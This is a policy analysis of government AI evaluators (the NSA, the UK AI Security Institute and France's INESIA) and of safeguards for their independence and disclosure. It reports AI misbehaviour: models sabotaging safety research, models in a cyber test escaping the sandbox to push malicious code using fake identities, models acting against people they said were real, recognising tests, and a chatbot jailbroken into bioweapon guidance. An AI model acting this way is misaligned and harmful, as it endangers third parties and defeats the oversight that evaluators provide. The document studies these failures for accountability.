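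The leaked definition differs from the order's, which relies on a score in hacking tests. It excludes open-weight models regardless of their hacking ability, and seems to include risks unrelated to hacking. What officials told the largest developers in August also suggests a scope wider than hacking. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the government would check that new models could not help make biological weapons, break into classified American systems, or penetrate the networks that control nuclear weapons. The NSA's experience is most relevant to the last two risks.

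During the 30-day review, companies would keep models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the rule would briefly restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which most proposals for AI oversight have neglected. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. That suits a test of what the public will receive, but a company could then use a powerful model internally for months before the government examined it.

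The final text had no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause, although officials had a recent example of such an incident. In July, OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

The strongest complaints came from companies that had been left out. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules, and that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Companies that release open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model at all. Others thought the exclusion would help firms trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obligations. Semafor reported a more practical worry, that companies nobody had briefed wouldn't volunteer because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

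The exclusion also leaves the leading Chinese models outside the framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, since it relies on developers' cooperation. CAISI has published its tests of several of these models, but outsiders have no comparable report on the closed American models that the NSA may be examining.

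Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Keeping the exact threshold secret may be justified, because a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below it. It is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing which offices review a model, what confidentiality terms apply or whether a developer can answer a finding. Allied governments are also waiting for officials to say whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

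### Access to "all the models"

In late August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba gave the clearest official statement of what the agency wants, telling a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One reported the remark and noted that he did not name any company, identify the models the NSA was using, or disclose whether anyone had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing it.

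The NSA was already a user as well as a tester. In April two sources told Mitchell that it was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes how the agency reportedly first tried the model on its own systems, then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, and then explored using it in attacks. The Financial Times was the source for the last step and, according to Tom's Hardware's summary, also reported that about half a dozen Anthropic staff were inside the agency to help.

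The offensive use remains unconfirmed, as Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) pointed out in June. In August The New York Times, relayed by Defense One, gave a more cautious account. Current and former officials said that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency looks for weaknesses in a foreign network before attacking it, but it can also find them without attacking.

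Meanwhile Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA. The company had pulled out of a $200 million contract with the department because it feared that officials could use its models for domestic surveillance or automated weapons. The department then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Because the NSA was using an Anthropic model and might have to judge it, an outsider could suspect the agency of bias for or against the company.

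Money and equipment were also a problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that American spy agencies were short of the most advanced chips. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the agency needed a separate deal to use the company's models. A presidential directive in June then required intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and to give their staff the best models without delay. The NSA thus had to adopt these models quickly at about the same time as the order required it to judge how dangerous they were.

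The intelligence agencies' role grew again in October. After leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

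The announcement gave the task force no power to test or block models. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes it as focused on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. But Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. An NSA tester whose finding displeased the companies might now have to defend it to an official also responsible for federal AI policy and America's lead in the field.

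### The encryption dispute and the rejected models

In December a dispute over encryption made some of these dealings public. On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that at least one important encryption method was weaker than people had believed. The agency urged organisations to move immediately to newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not consider this an immediate threat but were limiting customers' ability to look for more weaknesses.

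The rest comes from unnamed sources cited in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* by VandeHei (2026), who heads the news outlet Axios. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their work on code-breaking mathematics was going much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei did not know whether all of them had.

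He also claimed that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's approach.

VandeHei's claim calls for caution because he gave no names, dates or number of models and did not describe his sources. He attributed the rejections to the administration, not specifically to the NSA, and left unclear whether the "several" included Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the administration had openly taken off the market in June. If those two make up most of the total, the claim adds little new. Otherwise, it means officials have been secretly stopping American models under an order that expressly gives them no licensing power.

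The pause has better support. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, two anonymous people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google had virtually stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic had been waiting since October. The New York Times had reported the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic a few days earlier. The three outlets may have spoken to the same people. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the record that the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle how such research happens and "who sees what when", which suggests that the government had made some request.

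Reuters also reported that the NSA had shown the companies possible rules. People in the industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign intelligence services (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their research. The statement contradicts the reports less flatly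 than it seems to, because the NSA could have asked for a pause and still believed it was not slowing technology down. Another Reuters report, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026), adds that the agency did not immediately reply to a request for further comment.

The proposed first look resembles China's 48-hour rule, which gives the Chinese government early knowledge of unpatched software flaws. A weakness in an encryption method is valuable to a code-breaking agency until people stop using the method. Unlike China's rule, the NSA's proposal is neither published nor binding, and it may never take effect. The NSA also warned the public in December, which VandeHei says was sooner than the companies had expected. This is evidence that the agency's defensive mission can prevail, although nobody outside can tell whether the warning covered everything the agency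 had learned.

### The case for testing inside the NSA

Supporters of the NSA's role mainly cite its expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best models in tests and to handle an encryption emergency. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and it has long kept some of its best tools secret. VandeHei's claim is probably right about code-breaking but too strong about hacking in general, which CAISI and its British counterpart also test.

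Keeping the expertise in one place also makes oversight harder. If the NSA becomes the only agency able to judge how well an AI model can hack, the other offices on the consultation list will depend on it as NIST did over Dual EC. Those offices are supposed to check the NSA's work, but they will have to rely on the NSA to answer their questions.

Some tests require secret knowledge. Testing whether a model could break into a classified network requires knowing how the network works and what protects it. Knowledge of foreign spies' tools also matters, because a model that only equals what Russian hackers already have adds less danger than one that surpasses it. A civilian evaluator can't acquire this knowledge alone, but it can borrow people who have it, as CAISI's agreements already allow. The need for secret knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve the NSA in testing, but a weaker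 reason to give its director the final decision.

The NSA also has experience protecting dangerous material. A team that tests an unreleased model may end up with working attacks on software that millions of people use, and the NSA says foreign intelligence services are targeting AI companies' models, research and staff. But the agency can lose secrets too, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed, and how well it protects them has no bearing on whether its testers report honestly.

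### The case against, and the replies

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Defenders of the order can answer that civilians are already involved, since the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark and officials from several offices review each model under the leaked framework. But those officials are also part of the administration and have published none of the results. Their involvement would protect better against a mistake by the NSA than against a White House decision to suppress a finding.

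Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected on different grounds, accusing the administration of building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The formal reply is clause (c) and the right to decline access. How well that right protects companies depends on what happens to those that use it. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and after the June export controls they had good reason to. No public evidence shows that officials have punished a company for staying out, but no major American developer is known to have stayed out.

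The dispute over cryptography also raises the question of whether secrecy can work at all. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts argue that controls would harm national security. Altman replies that encryption is a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it.

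Even if a monopoly is impossible, a short delay could give banks and hospitals time to change their encryption before anyone publishes an attack. But one of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work because it had been classified.

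A pause also removes the people best placed to check the NSA. If the companies' cryptographers stop working on a weakness, the public has fewer independent opinions about how serious it is and how quickly to act. Two Microsoft employees warned about Dual EC when the NSA had not. Under the reported rules, researchers doing similar work at an AI company might need a clearance and would have to show the NSA any significant result first.

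### What the NSA gains from a model that can hack

A model that finds unknown software flaws can help the NSA with both of its missions, repairing American systems and getting into foreign ones. The same flaw often exists in both, because governments and companies around the world use the same products, so a patch also protects the people the NSA is spying on.

The NSA has an interest in using models' abilities, so it has a strong reason to find out how far they go. This should make it good at capability elicitation, and its private estimate of a model's hacking skill is therefore likely to be good, at least when it has enough chips. Problems are more likely in what it examines, what it passes on and what it recommends.

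The NSA might, for example, report a model's overall score accurately but withhold some of the software flaws the model had found. If a model found 100 unknown flaws during testing and the NSA reported only 90 to the software's makers, the score and the designation would be correct, but everyone who uses the affected products would remain exposed to the other ten. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this with an AI model. China's Ministry of State Security faces the same temptation with its vulnerability database.

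The order's clearinghouse for software flaws could reduce this risk, since the Treasury and CISA helped form it alongside the NSA. They would see flaws that companies submit and could object if the NSA wanted to delay a patch. But the order does not require the NSA to hand over flaws that it finds in its own tests. The order also lets developers attach terms to their models, including restrictions on use. The framework may therefore forbid the NSA to use a model for spying during the 30 days, but the public cannot check because the terms are in the unpublished document.

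The NSA might also designate too many models. A covered model is one the agency can ask to see before anyone else outside the company, so a wide definition gives it more models to examine and possibly to use. Setting the threshold too low would do the NSA little harm but could delay a developer by a month. Because the NSA hacks, the best outcome for it would be a model that it can use and its opponents can't. This gives it a reason to recommend keeping powerful models from the public even when release would do more good than harm.

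Testers also face the opposite pressure, to find that a model is ready. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the export controls, which taught staff that a government finding against a model can take away a tool they use. Analysts who depend on a model and work beside its makers' engineers may hesitate to write something that could get it withdrawn. The White House also wants American companies to move fast, so a favorable finding would please both a tester's colleagues and superiors.

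The NSA has more to gain from learning whether a model can break into a foreign ministry's network than from studying harms it cannot use, such as the model deceiving its users or giving dangerous medical advice. The classified benchmark leaves out such harms, so a model could pass it and still be unsafe in ways that matter more to most people. The public might take the agency's silence about those harms as approval.

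A developer can check the NSA's findings because it has the same model and can run it against the same software. Users of the Chinese database had no such check. Anthropic ran the first Mythos this way, found thousands of unknown flaws, and shared a preview with about 150 organisations so that they could start repairs. A developer could in principle notice that the NSA had kept a flaw to itself or exaggerated a danger, but it would then have to publicly accuse an agency whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

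## The UK AI Security Institute: a civilian body with intelligence staff

The NSA has operational uses for the models it tests. Britain's AI Security Institute examines many of the same models, but it belongs to a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and does no spying of its own. It still has close ties to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It has recruited from GCHQ, and a GCHQ official ran it until August 2026.

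By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its place in government has since become less clear. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) described DSIT in August as "now scrapped", but in the autumn the institute still called itself a directorate of DSIT on its homepage. Neither source places the institute under an intelligence agency.

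### Who runs the institute

Adam Beaumont was GCHQ's chief AI officer before he became the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the institute confirmed his appointment only after a journalist asked about it, a month after he had started. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026. A director who may return to an agency has a reason to stay on good terms with it, much as full-time prison doctors in England had a reason to please the Prison Service. Nothing public suggests that this incentive affected any of the institute's findings.

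His successor, Henry de Zoete, comes from politics and business. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* records that he was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He previously led the institute's research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. By November both men were signing letters as "Directors".

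The change of director weakened the institute's ties to GCHQ but kept it close to Downing Street. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones" across the country. Her two jobs gave the testers a direct route to the prime minister, but they also meant that someone who helped lead the government's search for dangers in AI was also helping to promote the technology. Leung is now the institute's vice-chair, and the Cabinet Office did not name a new chief technology officer in the announcement.

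Many of the other leaders come from AI companies. Leung once led a team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor who backed Anthropic early. He sold his stake after joining, which removed a conflict of interest but meant he missed out on later gains, as Anthropic's value has multiplied since then.

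GCHQ has also been represented on the institute's advisory board. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth named GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, as a member, along with a deputy national security adviser, Matt Collins, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. By mid-2026 the institute's description of the board mentioned "national security and machine learning leaders" but named only Bengio, so readers can't tell from it whether the head of GCHQ still advises the institute. An advisory board normally has no power over findings, but the institute would lose nothing by listing the board's members.

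### From safety to security

The government founded the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It gained a team on criminal misuse of AI, closer links with the national security agencies, and a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

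Hogarth played down the change. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that wants data and AI to serve society, said it was disappointed.

The AI Now Institute objected for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, noted that the defence partnership came just as large AI companies were moving into military and intelligence work. She warned against superficial checks, made in the name of security, that would give AI systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She thought these systems needed independent evaluation by people with no industry partnerships.

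Khlaaf identified a real conflict. A defence ministry that wants to use a model would like testers to find it fit for use, and the ministry's own laboratory now works with those testers. The institute promised in 2023 never to declare a system "safe", which limits how far anyone can present its work as approval. But a defence official could still cite a mild report as a reason to go ahead, and the public would probably not see a report written for the Ministry of Defence.

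The new name changed the institute's research less than critics might have feared. It still studies whether models behave as intended, whether people could control one that did not, and how chatbots influence opinion. Since the renaming, it has published a large study of political persuasion in *Science*. The change is more likely to have reduced work on discrimination by AI systems already in use, for example in hiring or welfare decisions. Such discrimination affects many people, but the institute does not list it among its research areas.

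### What it publishes and what it keeps back

The institute publishes far more than the NSA does. It issues a report on trends in frontier AI, research papers, and shorter accounts of particular tests. In 2024 it also released the software it uses to run its tests, called Inspect, as open source. Outside researchers can check the software for errors and run their own tests with it, but they can't repeat the institute's private tests without the questions and, for an unreleased model, the developer's permission.

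Some of what the AI Security Institute publishes is unwelcome to developers. In one series of tests, it examined whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research. Mythos Preview continued an attempt at sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute warned that the true figures could be higher, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. CAISI has published nothing comparable about an American model since it was renamed in 2025.

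The institute's work is also a partial check on CAISI's. In May, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The British institute looked only at hacking and found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The two estimates don't contradict each other, since they cover different abilities and use different methods. But the British estimate is useful to a reader who suspects the Commerce Department of exaggerating America's lead, because the institute does not answer to that department.

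A harsh report on an American company does the British government little harm at home. One on Google DeepMind would be a harder test of the institute's credibility, because the company is based in London and has a research agreement with the institute. The institute has at least found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Google's Gemini, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Star.

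The same article reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Reporters watched its staff wear down a chatbot's safeguards until it gave instructions for a biological weapon. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, so readers couldn't tell which company was responsible or ask whether it had fixed the fault. Once the fault is fixed, withholding the name mainly protects the company's reputation.

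Politicians can also help the institute publish. On 30 November 2026 it released de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought AI's abilities could grow beyond people's ability to control it, though they were "highly uncertain".

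Burnham had asked the directors to publish the letter. He quoted it to a parliamentary committee that day while calling for an international agreement on AI, which he hopes to secure when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Because the letter supported his case, it is weaker evidence of the institute's freedom than a letter that embarrassed him would have been. The directors' uncertainty counts in their favour, because a letter written only to support a campaign would probably have sounded more certain.

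### Access at the companies' discretion

The institute has no regulatory power, so it can't order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that it relies on the goodwill of the leading companies and that its early access to their models has come under threat. But they also call the institute highly effective, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting good scientists to government despite lower pay.

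Companies' goodwill has given the institute considerable access. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days later. The institute says its access includes a privileged view of how companies develop their models, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. Both statements could be true if companies explain their general approach but withhold the details.

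This dependence brings back some of the commercial pressure that a government employer was supposed to remove. Anthropic and OpenAI don't fund the institute, but without their unreleased models it would have little to offer that private evaluators could not. A company that disliked a report could respond more slowly to the institute's next request for access, or provide a less capable version of the model. The institute's staff know this even if no company threatens them. For ordinary findings about American models, the companies may well be a greater threat to the institute's independence than GCHQ.

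The British government has so far asked AI companies to cooperate but has not required them to. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. One of the four principles he wants other countries to accept is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The money could pay for more testers, but it would not require any company to give them a model to test.

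### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the institute had to decide how much to disclose about a failure of its own. It was testing how well seven models could break into two simulated computer networks, over 122 runs. To see what a skilled attacker might achieve, staff had given the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, models went beyond the simulated networks and acted against real people and organisations.

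In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gives enough figures to compare the models:

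| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five unnamed models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and the rest is large, but 21% is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere. The runs influenced one another, because one copy of the model left accounts and instructions online that later copies found and used. Most of the 17 actions also belonged to a single long effort. In some runs, the staff set up the task wrongly, which led the model to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But the institute noted that the model sometimes misbehaved even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

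Its account was quick and detailed. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute published its report on 4 August, with a longer technical paper. Before publishing, it told GitHub, which hosted the software project. It also contacted other people affected.

The institute openly acknowledges its mistakes in the report. Staff had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. They had no system for watching the test as it ran, so three days passed before general security monitoring raised the alarm. The institute also conceded that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

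In places, though, the institute presented the failure as a success. It called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and described the test as a "controlled evaluation". But the evaluation was not well controlled, because it reached strangers on the open internet, and the staff had not been looking for this behaviour. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar claim when it described the discovery of Huawei's defects as the system working properly.

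The institute also could not count on keeping the incident secret. GitHub, the maintainer and a member of the public who had opened the code each knew part of what had happened. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, which made openness easier. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, linked to the report the next day with the comment "It happened again." Even so, the institute published numbers that outsiders could use against it when it could have issued a few vague sentences.

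Press coverage relied mostly on the institute's own account. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) summarised it for a magazine read by civil servants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* added that the institute had searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Journalists had no independent way to check the figures.

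On 23 October, Anthropic published its own study of the records, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. The agreement is reassuring because Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test, while the institute had an interest in blaming the model. Anthropic did point out that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and added that this was no longer the institute's standard practice.

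The same day, the institute also published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AI Security Institute, 2026), in which it moved from the faults in its own setup to why the model had behaved as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They rebuilt the test as a simulation, ran models through it again, and separately asked the models which actions the task allowed.

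In August the institute had been unsure whether the model knew that its targets were real. In the new experiments, Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but it gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model seems to think it is in a test.

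XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better. Better training could explain the improvement, or the newer models might have behaved well because they recognised the test. The first explanation is better for Anthropic's business. Outsiders can weigh the two explanations only because the tester and the developer both published their reasoning, which rarely happens with a secret evaluation.

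The institute's main account does not name the software project, the people its models contacted or the five models that stayed within the rules. Protecting the people and the project is reasonable, since they did nothing wrong and publicity could attract imitators. The institute has less reason to withhold the names of the five models. With the names, readers could judge whether these were older or less capable models that behaved well simply because they could not do much, and companies could use the results when choosing a model. Some may have been unreleased, but the institute could have said so without naming them.

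In August the institute also said it intended to have METR, the nonprofit evaluator, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. The scope matters because a review limited to the model's behaviour would not examine the institute's management. The institute and Anthropic each had a reputation to protect, and neither had much reason to ask whether other evaluators with the same access would have made the same mistakes.

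The incident is better evidence of candour than the Huawei reports, because a British government evaluator exposed its own errors rather than a foreign supplier's. It is weaker evidence about GCHQ's influence, because publishing the story revealed no British intelligence method and GCHQ lost nothing it was using.

### France's version

France gave security officials a formal role from the start. In January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a government team of data specialists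 that helps regulators.

Formally, this gives security officials more authority than GCHQ has over the British institute. But the secretariat is not an intelligence service, and its agency ANSSI defends French networks without breaking into foreign ones. GCHQ does both, so its advice to British testers can come from people with an interest in leaving a flaw unfixed. INESIA's scientists also remain employed by their own institutions, so a researcher at Inria does not depend on the secretariat for promotion. The secretariat is more likely to influence which risks INESIA studies than to change what its scientists find.

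## Safeguards of independence and disclosure

INESIA's scientists keep their own employers, which limits what French security officials can do to their careers. Other safeguards limit what a host agency can do with a finding. Seven safeguards would address the main failures in the earlier cases, and AI evaluators already have some of them, at least in part.

### An employer without an intelligence mission

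An organisation that never breaks into foreign networks has no operational use for an unpatched software flaw, so it has one less reason to hide it. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute are both part of organisations like this. The NSA does break into foreign networks, so it could remove this conflict of interest only by handing its testing to another organisation.

A civilian evaluator has less access to secret knowledge, and civilian hosts such as the Commerce Department have interests too. NIST is a civilian agency, yet it deferred to the NSA over the Dual EC random number generator, so a civilian evaluator also needs enough money to hire experts who can tell an intelligence agency that it is wrong.

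AI companies have begun to set their own conditions for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. An NSA tester might not meet the condition of operational independence, because the agency reportedly uses Anthropic's models in its own work.

### Published methods and secret questions

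An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still publish its methods and their limitations, as Canada's guidance for evaluators recommends. CAISI did most of this for DeepSeek V4 Pro while keeping PortBench private, and the British institute releases its testing software for free. The NSA has published nothing comparable about its classified benchmark. The main drawback of publishing methods is that a developer who knows them can train a model to do well on that kind of test.

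An evaluator that keeps its questions secret could also swap them after seeing the results. To rule this out, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions before the test. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the file of questions. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work out the file from the string. A re-examiner with a security clearance could later recalculate the fingerprint from the secret file and check that it matches. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek, and a published fingerprint would have let someone confirm this.

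The same method would protect findings. If an evaluator published a dated fingerprint of each finding, nobody could quietly change the finding later, as the operators of the Chinese vulnerability database did with its dates. The evaluator would need to add random text to each finding before fingerprinting it, since outsiders could otherwise calculate the fingerprints of "dangerous" and "not dangerous" and see which one matched.

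Some researchers think evaluators should publish much more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If experts keep their evidence private, others can't improve the methods. This is a strong argument against secret tests for loss of control. It is a weaker argument against secret tests for hacking, because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't, and publishing the evidence may mean publishing the attack.

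### A fixed rule for publishing and redacting

A host agency is freest to suppress a finding when it decides whether to publish after seeing the result. A rule fixed before the test would set a date for the report, list the grounds for removing material and name the person who decides. It would also require every removal to be marked in the report and set an end date for any delay that gives a company time to repair a flaw.

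Even a bare list of completed tests would help. If a host withheld only adverse findings, readers could treat a missing report as a warning, because 67% of the models with missing reports were dangerous in the earlier example. Listing a test might reveal an unreleased model, so the evaluator could wait to list it until the model is released.

The main drawback of committing in advance to publish bad results is that a developer that volunteers a model may refuse access next time. No government evaluator has publicly made this commitment. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to share assessments "as appropriate", and an unpublished order stopped CAISI's reports in June.

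The nonprofit evaluator METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states at the top that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement lets readers know whether the published argument is complete without revealing the companies' secrets.

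### What METR could tell the public about withheld evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its own models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives the report's length as 186 pages. The report covers models that act against their developers' intentions (misalignment), models that automate AI research, and models that help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic let METR read the internal version.

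In October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Non-public examples had also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

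The last point is the most useful for judging secret evaluations, because readers learned which way the missing evidence pointed without seeing any of it. They also learned that the reassurance might not last, since a later model could overcome the limits it rested on. Someone cleared to read the NSA's assessments could publish similar statements without revealing a test question.

The reviewers disclosed the limits of their review. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed the whole review, but it did neither. According to the reviewers, its comments led to small changes but altered no conclusion. The veto was still a serious weakness, because if Anthropic had used it, the public might never have known that a review existed, whereas a redaction at least leaves a gap that readers can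 ask about.

METR had more access for its next assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

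Under the terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore knew that they had to take much of the estimate on trust.

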